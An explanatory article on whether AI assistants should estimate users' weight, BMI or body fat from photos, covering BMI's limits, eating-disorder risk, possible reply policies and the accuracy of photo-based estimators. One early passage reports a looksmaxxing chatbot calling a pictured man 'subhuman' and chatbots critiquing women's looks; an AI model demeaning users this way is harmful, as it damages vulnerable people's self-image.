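# Should AI assistants estimate body weight and shape from users' photos?

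## What is being asked when someone sends a photo and wants to know their weight?

General AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are vision-language assistants, which means they accept pictures as well as text. Some people send them photos of themselves and ask what they weigh, how much body fat they have or how their body looks. An assistant can give a figure, decline or change the subject, and it isn't obvious which it should do. A figure may be wrong, and even a correct one may hurt someone with an eating disorder. But many people ask for ordinary reasons and would find a refusal silly.

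In *How I Turned ChatGPT Into My Personal Nutrition Coach*, an article on the men's lifestyle site Art of Manliness, the writer describes a fairly typical request. He was 42 and trying to lose five pounds. He took a shirtless selfie, told ChatGPT that he weighed 195 pounds (88.5 kg) and asked it to estimate his body fat percentage. ChatGPT answered 13%, and a body scan the same day gave 12.6%. He went on to send a new selfie every week. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because it is one man's story and he supplied his weight with the picture. But he wanted a quantity that a body scan could check, and he had a use for it, while many requests lack one or the other.

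### Facts and judgements

Weight is the simplest thing to ask for. A bathroom scale can measure it, and an answer of 80 kg is right or wrong whoever is asking. Body mass index (BMI), which relates weight to height, and body fat percentage are facts too, although BMI takes a little arithmetic and measuring body fat requires much more equipment.

The change in weight between two photos is also a fact, since it is the difference between two measurements, but an estimate of it can be right even when both weight estimates are wrong. An assistant that guesses 4 kg too high in both March and June still gets the change right, but if its June guess is 4 kg too low instead, it will tell someone whose weight hasn't changed that they lost 8 kg.

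A description of shape can be partly measurable and partly a matter of judgment. Someone with a tape measure can check whether a person's waist is narrower than their hips, but whether that person is "stocky" or "slim" depends on whom the speaker is comparing them with.

Ratings of looks are purely judgements, though users don't always treat them that way. Al-Sibai's *Women With Body Image Issues Are Asking ChatGPT Something Terrible* summarises a Washington Post report about women who asked ChatGPT to critique their appearance. One woman, who uploaded her photo and asked how she could look better, praised ChatGPT's "level of objectivity". Molly White reports in her newsletter that a "looksmaxxing" chatbot (the word means trying to maximise one's attractiveness), listed on OpenAI's page of custom chatbots, analysed a photo of a man and called him "subhuman". No measurement could show that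 either chatbot was wrong, so it is hard to see what "objective" would mean here.

In practice, these requests overlap. Someone who types "do I look fat?" may want a number, and someone who asks for a number may want reassurance about their appearance. Numbers aren't neutral either, because BMI ranges have labels such as "overweight" and "obese."

### BMI and what it leaves out

BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet devised the formula in the 19th century, and Ancel Keys named it the body mass index in 1972. The man with the selfie is 6 feet tall (1.83 m), so his BMI is 88.5 ÷ (1.83 × 1.83), or about 26.4.

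*Adult BMI Categories*, from the US public health agency CDC, lists the standard BMI ranges and the matching weights for an adult 5 feet 9 inches (175 cm) tall. The kilogram figures here are converted from pounds.

| Category | BMI | Weight at 5 ft 9 in |
|---|---|---|
| Underweight | below 18.5 | 124 lb or less (56 kg) |
| Healthy weight | 18.5 to below 25 | 125–168 lb (57–76 kg) |
| Overweight | 25 to below 30 | 169–202 lb (77–92 kg) |
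| Class 1 obesity | 30 to below 35 | 203–236 lb (92–107 kg) |
| Class 2 obesity | 35 to below 40 | 237–270 lb (108–122 kg) |
| Class 3 (severe) obesity | 40 or more | 271 lb or more (123 kg) |

With a BMI of 26.4, the man counts as overweight even though he has only 12.6% body fat. This happens because BMI is calculated from weight and height alone. As the CDC points out, it doesn't distinguish fat from muscle and bone, or show where on the body the fat sits. The location matters for health because fat around the abdominal organs is more strongly associated with diabetes and heart disease than fat under the skin.

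People with the same BMI can have very different amounts of body fat. *Clinical Assessment of Obesity Beyond Body Mass Index* (Udroiu, Albai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Americans with a BMI of 25, the border between healthy weight and overweight. Body fat ranged from 14% to 35% among the men and from 26% to 43% among the women. The BMI cutoffs also don't suit all populations equally well. Asian adults tend to have more fat at a given BMI than Europeans, so an Indian consensus group starts overweight at 23 and obesity at 25. Adult cutoffs don't apply to children and teenagers, whose BMI doctors compare with that of others of the same age and sex.

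BMI is still useful because it costs almost nothing to measure and tracks the risk of disease reasonably well across large groups. But a person asking about their own photo is asking about an individual, and *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity*, the 2025 report of an expert commission, recommends BMI for studying populations and for screening, "rather than as an individual measure of health".

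### Body fat percentage and the scan behind it

Body fat percentage is the share of a person's mass that is fat. Someone who weighs 80 kg and carries 20 kg of fat has 25% body fat. Researchers usually check estimates of it against dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), the kind of scan the man with the selfie had. A DXA machine passes a very low dose of X-rays at two energies through the body. Fat, lean tissue and bone weaken the two beams by different amounts, and the software uses those differences to calculate how much of each is present.

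DXA is the reference method, but it also has errors. *Methodological standards for body composition assessment*, an expert guide from 2026, rates its precision as high, meaning that repeated scans on one machine agree closely. Its accuracy is less certain and varies with the make of scanner, the people scanned and the method used for comparison. The decimal in "12.6%" therefore makes the figure look more accurate than it may be.

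Milanese, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *The WHO BMI System Misclassifies Weight Status in Adults*, used DXA to test the BMI bands on 1,351 adults in northern Italy. They classified each person by BMI and by body fat, with fat cut-offs that depend on age and sex. For men aged 40 to 59, normal body fat runs from 11% up to 23%, which puts the man with the selfie near the lean end of normal. The two methods disagreed for 32.5% of the sample. Of the people BMI classed as overweight, 53.4% belonged in another category, mostly normal. The participants were all white and came from a single region, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but even an assistant that guessed a user's BMI perfectly would often misclassify their weight status.

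### How to read an error figure

Studies of photo estimates mostly report one of two averages. Suppose a system guesses the weights of three people. Ana weighs 50 kg and the guess is 56. Ben weighs 75 kg and the guess is 72. Carl weighs 120 kg and the guess is 111.

The misses are 6, 3 and 9 kg. Their average, (6 + 3 + 9) ÷ 3 = 6 kg, is the mean absolute error (MAE). "Absolute" means that the direction of each miss is ignored. If the signs were kept, Ana's +6 would partly cancel Ben's −3 and Carl's −9, and the average would be −2 kg, making the estimates look more accurate than they were.

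The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of the misses, each taken as a percentage of the person's true weight. The misses are 12% for Ana, 4% for Ben and 7.5% for Carl, so the MAPE is about 7.8%. Ana's miss is the largest relative to her weight, although Carl's is the largest in kilograms.

Both averages can hide what matters to a given person. If Ana is 1.65 m tall, her true BMI is 18.4, which is underweight. The guess puts her at 20.6, in the healthy range, even though its error is exactly average. The unit also matters, because an MAE of 3 BMI points sounds better than an MAE of 6 kg but equals about 9 kg for someone 1.75 m tall.

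### Assistants and specialised estimators

Error figures also depend on the kind of system that made the estimate. A specialised estimator is a model that developers train only to predict weight, BMI or body fat from images, using data from people whose measurements are known. *Digital Scale* (2025) presents one that runs on a smartphone and predicts BMI from its camera images. The University of Cambridge's *Body fat accurately predicted from AI-powered smartphone app* describes another, which its developers built with more than 20,000 DXA scans from 12,000 participants in a long-running health study.

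A vision-language assistant is a general-purpose model, so a good result from a specialised estimator doesn't guarantee that the assistant can estimate weight well. But it has the advantage of being able to hold a conversation. It can ask how tall the user is, or take a stated weight into account, as ChatGPT could in the selfie case. It can also ask why the person wants to know, or decline to answer.

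### Who might be asking

Eating disorders are mental illnesses that involve disturbed eating and, usually, an intense preoccupation with weight or shape. They include anorexia nervosa (restricting food, with a fear of gaining weight), bulimia nervosa (bingeing and then purging, fasting or exercising to make up for it) and binge-eating disorder. *Eating Disorders* (2025), a review in the medical journal JAMA, estimates that 2% to 5% of people worldwide have one at some point in their lives. Estimates for young people are much less certain. *The global prevalence of eating disorders in children and young people* (Faria, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 5.23% at any given time, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41% to 10.05%.

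Body dysmorphic disorder is a preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that other people can't see or barely notice. The diagnostic criteria, reproduced in PsychiatryOnline's *Body Dysmorphic Disorder Said to Be Significantly Impairing in Adolescence* (2024), also require repetitive behaviour, such as checking mirrors or seeking reassurance, and serious distress or impairment. When someone worries about weight or fat and meets the criteria for an eating disorder, the eating disorder can be the better explanation for the worry.

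*Epidemiology of Body Dysmorphic Disorder and Appearance Preoccupation in Youth* (Krebs, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found body dysmorphic disorder in 1.9% of adolescents in a large English survey. *Prevalence of Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Pérez‐Buenfil and Morales‐Sánchez, 2025) pooled 62 studies and got a much higher figure, 17%. Many of those studies relied on screening questionnaires without a psychiatric evaluation, whereas the English survey used a diagnostic assessment that clinicians rated. A figure near 2% is therefore more believable for the general population.

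A vulnerable user is someone who has one of these conditions, is recovering from one or is at high risk of developing one. At these rates, an assistant with hundreds of millions of users will have millions of vulnerable users. Therapists already report that some patients upload photos of themselves to chatbots.

### Three ways to reply

Faced with a photo and a question about weight, an assistant could follow any of three policies.

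- **Refusal:** the assistant says that it will not estimate. "I don't estimate people's weight or body fat from photos."
- **Hedged range:** it gives an interval and states how unsure it is. "My rough guess is 68 to 84 kg, but photos are misleading and your real weight could fall outside that."
- **Deflection:** it neither estimates nor openly declines, and turns to something else. "What has got you thinking about your weight today?"

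Real replies don't always fit one category. *PrivMark* (2026), a paper on altering photos so that vision-language models reveal less about the people in them, includes two replies to a question about a pictured person's weight. One is a plain refusal. The other describes the person as very muscular and looking like a bodybuilder but gives no weight, which is close to deflection even if nobody intended it.

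Human experts deliberately combine the policies. Emily Hemendinger, a therapist interviewed in *What Are the Dangers Around AI and Body Image?* (Hastings, 2025), tells patients and friends outright that she won't comment on their appearance, and recommends asking how they feel instead. She refuses before changing the subject, and because she refuses openly, the change doesn't seem evasive.

Hemendinger, however, usually knows who is in front of her. Suppose the honest estimate is 62 kg. For someone settling a bet with a friend, the number is trivial. It might help a carer who needs a rough weight for a drug dose and can't get the patient onto a scale. Someone with anorexia who was hoping for 55 kg may take it as a reason to skip dinner.

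The assistant may receive much the same photo and the same few words in each case. It can't tell from the person's body who is ill, because most people with eating disorders are in the typical or overweight range, according to SAMHSA's *Strengthening Systems to Address Eating Disorders* (2026), a paper for the US mental health agency. Waiting for users to mention a disorder will also miss some people. Krebs and colleagues warn that young people with body dysmorphic disorder tend not to bring up their symptoms unless someone asks directly. The dispute is over what an assistant should do with a weight estimate when it often can't tell which case it is dealing with.

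## How can a photo reveal weight, and what can it not reveal?

A photo shows a person's outline, some shading and the background. To estimate weight from it, a system has to infer things the photo doesn't contain, such as the person's actual size and how deep their body is from front to back. Some systems build a 3D model of the body and calculate its volume. Others use a neural network to predict BMI directly from the image, and vision-language assistants write a number as part of a sentence.

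### Building a 3D body and weighing it

Barrington and Farid (2023), in *A comparative analysis of human and AI performance in forensic estimation*, tested a system that estimates height and weight using a digital mannequin with adjustable joints and build. The software finds landmarks in the photo, such as shoulders, elbows and knees, and bends the mannequin until its own landmarks line up with them. Landmarks capture posture but reveal little about build, because a thin person and a heavy one can have their elbows in the same places. The version that Barrington and Farid used therefore also adjusts the mannequin's overall shape. The software then resizes the mannequin to real-world units, stands it upright and measures it from head to foot. Finally, it multiplies the mannequin's volume by a density of 1,023 kg per cubic metre, so a body of 70 litres comes out at 71.6 kg.

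That density assumes 34% body fat. Fat weighs about 0.9 kg per litre and the rest of the body about 1.1 kg, so leaner people are denser. At 15% fat, the same 70 litres would weigh about 74.5 kg, only 3 kg more. An error in the estimated volume can change the result by much more than that.

A photo from the front shows how wide a waist is but not how deep. *An Empirical Study of Monocular Human Body Measurement Under Weak Calibration* (Sekar, 2026) compared several methods on four people filmed with a laptop webcam. For one person with a 37.5-inch (95 cm) waist, two methods that used only a front view estimated 30.4 and 27.7 inches. A third method, which added a side view and treated the waist as an ellipse, estimated 37.6 inches. It also set the scale differently, so the side view may not fully explain the better estimate, and four people are too few to establish an error rate. Most users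 send one photo, so the system has to guess the waist's depth from data on other people's bodies.

Models that fit a 3D body to a single photo have become much more accurate. On photos with ambiguous scale, Meta's *SAM 3D Body* (2026) misplaced points on the body surface by 59 mm on average, compared with 113 and 118 mm for two earlier models. But these scores can make a system look better at estimating weight than it is. Zhu, Modi and colleagues point out in *MetricPose* (2026) that researchers usually line up the estimated and true bodies at the pelvis before measuring the error. Some also rescale one body to match the other, which removes the error in overall size, the error that matters most for weight.

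### Going straight from the image to a BMI

*Digital Scale*, the smartphone estimator from the previous section, does not use the mannequin. It uses DenseNet-201, a neural network that slides many small filters across the image. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Early filters pick out edges, and later ones combine them into larger patterns. Each layer in a DenseNet receives the maps from all the earlier layers in its block, rather than only from the layer just before it as in an ordinary network of this type, so fine details remain available alongside the larger patterns.

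The developers also added "squeeze-and-excitation" blocks, a simple form of attention. Each block averages every map to a single number and passes these numbers through two small layers, which produce a scaling factor for each map. The block then multiplies each map by its factor, which strengthens the patterns that are useful for that picture and weakens the rest. Finally, the network outputs one number, the BMI.

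The developers trained the network on photos of people who had reported their height and weight, adjusting it to minimize the average squared error of its BMI predictions. They didn't specify which features it should use, so it can use anything in those photos that helps to predict BMI, such as the belly, the face or the way people stand. This makes it hard to know what the network relies on and whether that will still work on different photos. Before training, the developers also removed about 16% of their 84,963 images, mostly because the person took up too little of the frame, and also because of odd poses and camera angles. The app applies similar checks to new photos, but people can upload almost any photo to a general assistant.

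Some systems mix the two methods. *Body Weight Estimation Using Virtual Anthropometric Measurements From a Single Image* (2023) combines measurements from a 3D reconstruction with features of the face and body. Google's PhotoScan, which Zhou and Metwally (2026) describe in *Seeing beyond BMI*, estimates body fat from front and side photos, but its network also receives the person's sex, height and weight, so its results can't show how well a photo reveals weight.

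### Answering in words

A vision-language assistant cuts the image into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and feeds these lists to a language model along with the user's question. The model then writes its answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation. It produces an estimate such as "about 75 kg" in the same way, without necessarily calculating the person's volume or using a formula, although it may reason about a door frame in the background or the fit of a shirt. It probably learned how weight relates to appearance from pictures that appeared online next to people's weights.

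*PhysQuantAgent* (Yokomizo, Miyanishi et al., 2026) tested how well assistants estimate the mass of everyday objects and found that they often relied on superficial visual cues. The score is the smaller of the true and estimated mass divided by the larger, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 means wrong by a factor of two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored 0.721, which rose to 0.754 when the researchers drew the object's real dimensions onto the image. The gain was small, perhaps because one of two similar-looking objects can be hollow and the other solid. Human bodies vary much less in density, so knowing the size should help more with people, but the study didn't test that.

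An assistant can also use a body-fitting tool. *ChatHuman* (2024) describes a language model that receives such a tool's measurements as text. In one training example, the tool reports a height of 1.82 m and a weight of 80.2 kg, with a warning that these may be inaccurate. The model is trained to answer 1.98 m and 87.3 kg instead. The tool's height estimate was 16 cm too low, so the model had to learn when not to rely on the tool.

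Assistants usually choose words with some randomness, so the same photo can produce different numbers. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* repeatedly tested four leading models on photos of 13 meals, and the carbohydrate estimates for a single photo kept changing. Those photos showed food, but assistants generate estimates of body weight in the same way.

### Why a small person can look like a large one

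All of these systems face scale ambiguity: a small body near the camera and a large one farther away can give the same image. The simplest model of a camera, the pinhole camera, shows why. Light from the person passes in straight lines through a small hole and lands on a sensor behind it. The person and their image form two triangles with the same angles, so their sides are in proportion:

image height ÷ focal length = body height ÷ distance

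The focal length here is the distance from the hole to the sensor. Rearranged, this gives:

image height = focal length × body height ÷ distance

Suppose two people have exactly the same shape, but one is 10% larger in every direction. If the larger person stands 10% farther from the same camera, both will appear the same size in their photos.

| | Smaller person | Larger person |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.60 m | 1.76 m |
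| Distance from camera | 2.00 m | 2.20 m |
| Height of image on sensor | 4 mm | 4 mm |
| Weight | 60 kg | about 80 kg |
| BMI | 23.4 | 25.8 |

If one person is 1.1 times as tall, as wide and as deep as another, their volume is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33 times as great, and so is their weight. But if the larger person stands 1.1 times as far from the camera, both bodies produce the same image, and a sharper camera wouldn't help tell them apart. Only something else in the scene, or knowledge about the person, can do that.

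Misjudging a person's size affects a BMI estimate much less than a weight estimate. Weight grows with the cube of the scale, but BMI divides weight by height squared, so it grows only in proportion to the scale. A 10% error in size therefore leads to a 33% error in weight but only a 10% error in BMI, which is why BMI is easier to estimate from a photo. A 10% difference in BMI can still matter, since these two people fall on either side of the line between healthy weight and overweight. In real life, tall adults are rarely exact enlargements of short ones, so the gap in weight is usually smaller than 20 kg.

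Without other information, a system assumes that a person's height is typical. According to *BLADE* (2024), 95% of women are between 150.6 and 178.8 cm tall, and 95% of men are between 163.2 and 193.6 cm. For a given body shape, weight increases with the cube of height, so an error in height produces a larger percentage error in weight. If a system gets a woman's shape exactly right and assumes that her height is in the middle of the women's range, the true weight of a woman within that range could be as much as 24% lower or 28% higher than the estimate.

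The assumption can fail badly for people outside the typical range. Zhu and colleagues explain that a system trained mostly on adults may mistake a child for an adult standing farther away. When they simulated a very small figure 5 m from the camera, *SAM 3D Body* got the distance wrong by more than 4 m. Their own system, which used measurements from a depth sensor, reduced the error to about 7 cm. More training data hasn't solved the problem. In *DuoMo*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) still found height to be a large source of ambiguity, and trained their model to accept a person's height when it is available.

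### What a known length is worth

One known length in a photo can set the scale. For example, a system can work out a person's size from the width of a door and the person's distance from it. But a percentage error in the known length roughly triples in the weight estimate, so the length must be very accurate.

Barrington and Farid's system judges body size using the distance between the pupils, which it assumes is 6.17 cm for every woman and 6.40 cm for every man. Among women, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, is 0.36 cm, or 5.8% of the average. Because estimated weight scales with the cube of length, the resulting weight error is about three times as large, 17 to 18%, even if the system does everything else perfectly. If a 60 kg woman's pupils are 5.81 cm apart, one standard deviation closer than average, the system makes her whole body too large and estimates 72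 kg. If they are 6.53 cm apart, it estimates 51 kg. About a third of women have pupil distances outside this range.

Assuming an average pupil distance may give a less accurate scale for a photo than assuming an average height. American women average 161 cm tall, with a standard deviation of 7 cm, or 4.3%. A system that assumed this height for every woman would therefore have a typical scale error of 4.3%, compared with 5.8% when it assumes the same pupil distance. This is consistent with Barrington and Farid's finding that their system estimated height no better than guessing the average for the person's sex.

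Familiar objects in a photo can help set its scale, especially when there are several. In *UniMetric*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model for the plausible heights of things such as cars, doors and pedestrians, and used the answers to set the scale of a scene. Depending on the dataset, the average scale error was 4.5% to 7.2% with a single observation and 1.1% to 2.2% with up to 50. The lower range would mean a weight error of roughly 3% to 7%. But this was close to a best case, because the researchers supplied the exact relative heights of the objects and used whole sequences of images. A single photo taken in a bathroom mirror may include only a couple of familiar objects, such as a door and a towel.

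*Digital Scale* suggests that users could include an object of standard size in the photo, such as a credit card or a sheet of paper, as a reference for scale. The estimate will be too low if the object is closer to the camera than the person is. Suppose someone who weighs 60 kg stands 2 m from the camera and holds a card 20 cm in front of their body. A system that assumes the card and the body are at the same distance will make the person 10% too small in height, width and depth, and will estimate their weight at about 44 kg.

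Asking for the person's height is much easier. Most adults know their height to within a couple of centimetres, and an error of 2 cm changes the weight estimate by only about 4%. An accurate height removes most of the scale problem, but it can't show the back or side of the body or what is under the clothes.

### Why estimates drift towards the average

Even a system given everyone's height would tend to overestimate the weight of thin people and underestimate the weight of heavy people, because minimizing squared error moves its estimates towards the average.

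If a photo were so blurry that it contained no information about the person, the best guess of their BMI would be the average, say 27. With a perfect photo and a perfect system, the best guess would be their true BMI. Real photos are between these extremes, so the best guess falls between the average and the true BMI.

How far they shrink depends on R², the share of the variation in true BMI that the estimates account for. It is 0 for the blurry photo and 1 for the perfect one. The best predictor has errors that are unrelated to its own estimates. If its estimates of 30 were usually too low, for example, the developers could improve it by raising them. Each true value is the estimate plus such an error, so the covariance of the estimates with the true values (how strongly the two rise and fall together) equals the variance of the estimates. Dividing this by the variance of the true values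 gives the number of units by which the expected estimate moves for each unit of true BMI. That ratio is also R². In the linear case, then:

expected estimate = average + R² × (true value − average)

Lee and Chen (2026) derive this for ordinary linear regression in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) extends the point to machine-learning models trained to minimise squared error, as *Digital Scale* was.

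If a system's R² is 0.6 and the average BMI is 27, a person with a BMI of 17, which is clearly underweight, gets an expected estimate of 27 + 0.6 × (17 − 27) = 21, in the middle of the healthy range. If they are 1.70 m tall, they weigh 49 kg, but the estimate is 61 kg. Someone with a BMI of 40 gets an expected estimate of 34.8, which moves them from class 3 obesity to class 1.

People who receive an estimate of 21 have an average BMI of 21, so the system isn't biased in the usual sense. But an underweight person in that group gets the same estimate as everyone else in it, and most of them are not underweight.

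Real estimates show the same pattern. *A method for measuring human body composition using digital images* compared body fat estimates from photos with DXA scans. Among children, the averages were nearly identical, at 26.7% and 27.0%. The standard deviation was 9.2 percentage points for the scans and 7.4 for the estimates, so the estimates understated the difference between the leanest and fattest children. The estimates' standard deviation is almost exactly what the formula predicts, given their correlation of 0.80 with the scans. Estimates for adults also varied less than their scans.

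Developers can undo the shrinkage by stretching the estimates away from the average, and Lee and Chen propose a method for doing so. But stretching makes errors larger overall. In the example above, if true BMIs have a standard deviation of 6, it raises the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 3.8 to 4.9 BMI points. Developers who want the best average score have little reason to stretch the estimates, even though it would help people with very low or very high BMIs.

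The average also depends on who is in the training data. *Face-to-BMI* (2017) trained its model on 4,206 faces, of which only seven belonged to underweight people and more than half to people with a BMI above 30. A model trained on such data will shift its estimates for thin people towards the obese range. With an average of 33, the estimate for the person whose BMI is 17 would be 23.4.

Assistants learn to predict text, so the formula may not fit them exactly. But if an assistant picked its number at random from the BMIs of people who look like the one in the photo, the average of its answers would equal the best guess and so would shrink just as much. An assistant could avoid this only by reading bodies better or by overstating the differences between them.

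People also tend to judge bodies as closer to average than they are, even their own. In *What size and shape am I?* (Brokjøb, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026), 269 women adjusted a computer-generated figure to match what they thought was their own size. Thinner women tended to choose a figure that was too large, and heavier women one that was too small. Women who worried more about their bodies also chose larger figures, whatever their actual BMI. An underweight woman who already overestimates her size may therefore get a photo estimate that is also too high, and take it as confirmation.

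### Clothing, pose, lenses, muscle and editing

Loose clothing hides the outline that a system needs. One person in Sekar's study, who wore a loose garment, had a 29-inch (74 cm) waist. The method that had been nearly perfect for the 37.5-inch waist estimated this one at 37.1 inches (94 cm). If a waist is enlarged by that much in every direction, its cross-section is about 63% larger, so a system that calculated volume from it would greatly overestimate the person's weight by treating fabric and air as part of the body.

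Pose can change apparent height by up to 6 cm, according to research that Barrington and Farid cite. Suppose someone 1.70 m tall slouches and looks 1.64 m tall. If the software is given their real height but treats them as standing straight, it will make their body 3.7% too large in every dimension and overestimate their weight by about 11%. A mannequin with movable joints can correct for this if the software detects the slouch.

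Lenses and distance change a body's apparent shape as well as its size, because the parts nearest the camera look larger. A belly or chin that is 10 cm closer to the camera than the rest of the person looks about 3% too large from 3 m away and 25% too large from 50 cm. A system could correct for this if it knew the distance, but users rarely provide it. *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?* (2017) found that when the distance is unknown, faces with significantly different 3D shapes can match the same points in a photo. A selfie taken at arm's length is therefore a poor basis for judging how full a face is.

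Muscle is mostly a problem for estimates of body fat. A body with 15% fat is only about 4% denser than one of the same volume with 34% fat. To tell them apart by density, a system would need measurements of both weight and volume accurate to within a few per cent, which a photo can't provide. The system has to rely instead on visible signs, such as muscle definition or where fat sits on the body. Lighting and tensed muscles can change how defined the muscles look within seconds, and no ordinary photo shows the fat around the organs.

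Editing a photo can distort the estimate from any of these methods. If someone uses an app to make their body 5% narrower, and the system assumes it is also 5% less deep, the estimated volume falls by almost 10%. Stretching the whole photo vertically by 5% has nearly the same effect when the system has the person's height. Users may not know their photo has been changed, since some phone cameras and apps apply slimming filters automatically.

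## How accurate are estimates from photos?

The best specialised estimators misjudge BMI by about 8% on average when the photos resemble their training data, and by about 13% when they don't. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the evidence on assistants comes from tests with meals, household objects and burns.

### BMI from a full-body photo

The largest study is *Digital Scale*, whose neural network the previous section described. Its 84,963 photos came from 25,353 participants in WayBetter, a weight-loss programme that people join through an app. Participants took a front-facing, full-body photo of themselves and entered their weight. To prevent cheating, they also had to send a picture of their scale with a random word written on paper, and human referees checked the submissions. The weights are therefore more reliable than most self-reported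 ones, but the heights are less reliable than the weights because participants entered them at the start of the programme without similar checks.

The developers' filtering software removed 13,642 photos. It dropped 12,402 because the person filled too little of the frame, 2,052 because of the pose, and 513 because it couldn't detect a person clearly enough. Some photos failed more than one check. To find bad poses, the software marked 17 points on each body and sorted the photos into four groups by where those points lay. WayBetter staff looked through the groups and kept two, which showed people standing upright with their arms either at their sides or raised to hold a camera. They rejected the other two, one of which contained a single image that didn't show a human.

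The developers trained the network on 70% of the remaining photos, used 15% to monitor the training and kept 15% for the final test. They put all of each person's photos in the same portion, so the network couldn't do well in the test just by recognising people. They also cropped the photos to see how much the estimate depends on the whole body being visible.

| Part of the photo | MAPE for BMI | MAE in BMI points | MAE in weight |
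|---|---|---|---|
| Full body | 7.9% | 2.56 | 7.3 kg |
| Head and torso | 9.1% | 2.97 | 8.4 kg |
| Face only | 11.1% | 3.66 | 10.4 kg |

Estimating from the face alone adds 1.1 BMI points to the network's average error, which is less than one might expect. But these faces came from photos that showed the whole body, so the camera can't have been very close. A selfie at arm's length distorts the face, and this test doesn't show how accurate the network would be on such photos.

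The network predicts BMI, which can be converted to kilograms only with a height. Dividing each weight error by the matching BMI error gives about 2.84, the square of a height of 1.69 m, so the developers seem to have used participants' reported heights for the conversion. A system that also had to guess height would probably have larger errors in kilograms.

An average error of 2.56 points is large enough to move someone with a BMI of 27.5, the middle of the overweight range, into another category. The developers warn about this and say that clinical use needs more research. The figures also describe mainly heavy people. If 2.56 points is about 7.9% of the typical BMI in the test, that BMI was around 32, which isn't surprising for a weight-loss programme.

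### Photos from a different source

The developers also tested the network on VisualBodyToBMI, a public collection of 5,900 full-body photos from social media, none of which they had used in training. The average error rose from 7.9% to 13.4%. For a 75 kg person of known height, that means being off by 10 kg instead of 6 kg.

Most of the increase in error came from the mismatch between the two sets of photos, since the new photos weren't much harder in themselves. When the developers trained the same network on VisualBodyToBMI alone, its error on that collection was 8.75%. They then took the network trained on WayBetter's photos and trained it further on the new collection. This brought the error down to 8.56%, barely better than without the WayBetter photos. A smaller version of the network did worse with the WayBetter photos (10.7%) than without them (9.3%).

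Fine-tuning only the last layer, which turns the patterns the network finds in an image into a number, left the error at 13.0%. Fine-tuning that layer would have fixed the problem if the network's estimates had been consistently too high or too low, so the patterns themselves seem not to have carried over well.

Like people taking photos at home, WayBetter's participants used their own phones, but they had instructions, and the referees and software rejected photos that didn't follow them. Someone who uploads a picture from last summer's holiday hasn't followed any instructions, and can't fine-tune the network, which takes many photos of people with known BMIs. For a photo like this, 13% is a better guide than 8%, and it may still be optimistic, because the photos in VisualBodyToBMI at least show the whole body from the front.

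In *SinBMI*, Noy, Sagi and Spingarn Eliezer combined VisualBodyToBMI with 4,189 photos from Reddit posts about dieting. They trained a much smaller network on the combined photos and reported an error of 9.38%, or 2.92 BMI points, on the same kind of photos. The errors were larger for people with a BMI below 18.5 or above 40, who appeared in few of the photos.

### Earlier estimators and why small studies look best

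*Digital Scale* also lists earlier estimators, giving the best result that each one reported. Most of them are in this table.

| Year | Photos | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14,500 faces | 3.14 BMI points |
| 2018 | 1,026 celebrity faces | 2.3 BMI points |
| 2019 | 5,900 full-body photos of 2,950 people | 3.76 BMI points |
| 2020 | 4,400 photos from social media | 9.8 kg |
| 2021 | Silhouettes of 161 people | 1.20 BMI points |
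| 2022 | Phone photos of 134 people | 2.16 points of body fat |
| 2022 | The 2019 photos and 4,190 more from social media | 3.03 BMI points |
| 2023 | 1,000 people from the front, side and back | 3.12 BMI points |
| 2023 | Faces of celebrities and prisoners | 7.54 kg |

On large collections of photos, the error in BMI estimates has stayed near 3 points for more than a decade. The lowest error by far, 1.20 points, comes from one of the smallest studies, which used silhouettes. Several explanations for that result are more likely than silhouettes working better than photos.

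Researchers with few participants can control how they photograph them. According to Noy and colleagues, the 161-person method used several images of each person and needed their poses to line up. If everyone also stands at the same distance from the camera, the scale ambiguity mostly disappears.

Errors also tend to be smaller when the people in a study have similar BMIs. If everyone has a BMI between 22 and 26, a system that always answers 24 will never be more than 2 points off, even though it ignores the photo. This may partly explain why the error was so low for the celebrity faces.

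Luck also matters more in a small test, because a few participants whose weight or shape is easy to estimate can improve the average a lot. Researchers are more likely to publish and cite a good result than a bad one.

The comparison is unfair to the large collections in one respect, because people on social media report their own weight and height, whereas researchers can weigh 161 people themselves. If someone understates their weight by 5 kg, a perfect estimate will count as a 5 kg error. Some of the gap therefore comes from misreporting, though nobody knows how much.

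### Body fat checked against a scan

The 134-person study in the table is more convincing than you might expect from its size, because the researchers checked every body fat estimate against a DXA scan. *Smartphone camera based assessment of adiposity* (Majmudar, Chandra and colleagues, 2022) studied healthy adults aged 21 to 76, with BMIs from 18.5 to 51.6, at two US research centres. A neural network estimated each person's body fat percentage from two phone photos, and the researchers also measured participants with devices already on the market.

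| Method | People measured | Average error against DXA |
|---|---|---|
| Phone photos | 134 | 2.2 points |
| Three home devices that pass a weak current through the body | 123–131 | 4.5, 4.9 and 5.9 points |
| Two professional versions of the same | 64–70 | 3.1 and 4.7 points |
| Air displacement chamber | 70 | 3.1 points |

Estimates from the photos were more accurate than those from every other method, including an enclosed chamber that measures a person's volume from the air they displace. For about 95% of people, the photo estimate was within roughly 5.5 percentage points of the scan. A man with 20% body fat could still get an estimate of 15%, which would look quite different.

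The photos were also unusually good. The network was trained on people who wore minimal, close-fitting clothing and stood in a set pose. Majmudar and colleagues warn that a tilted camera, a held-in belly or a large meal beforehand could make the estimate worse, in addition to the usual problems with clothes, lighting and flexed muscles. They excluded four of the 138 people enrolled because of poor image quality. Amazon also had an interest in the outcome, because it sponsored the study and the study tested a feature of its own Halo app, as reported in Fierce Biotech's *Amazon Halo's AI-powered body fat calculator on par with lab-quality devices*.

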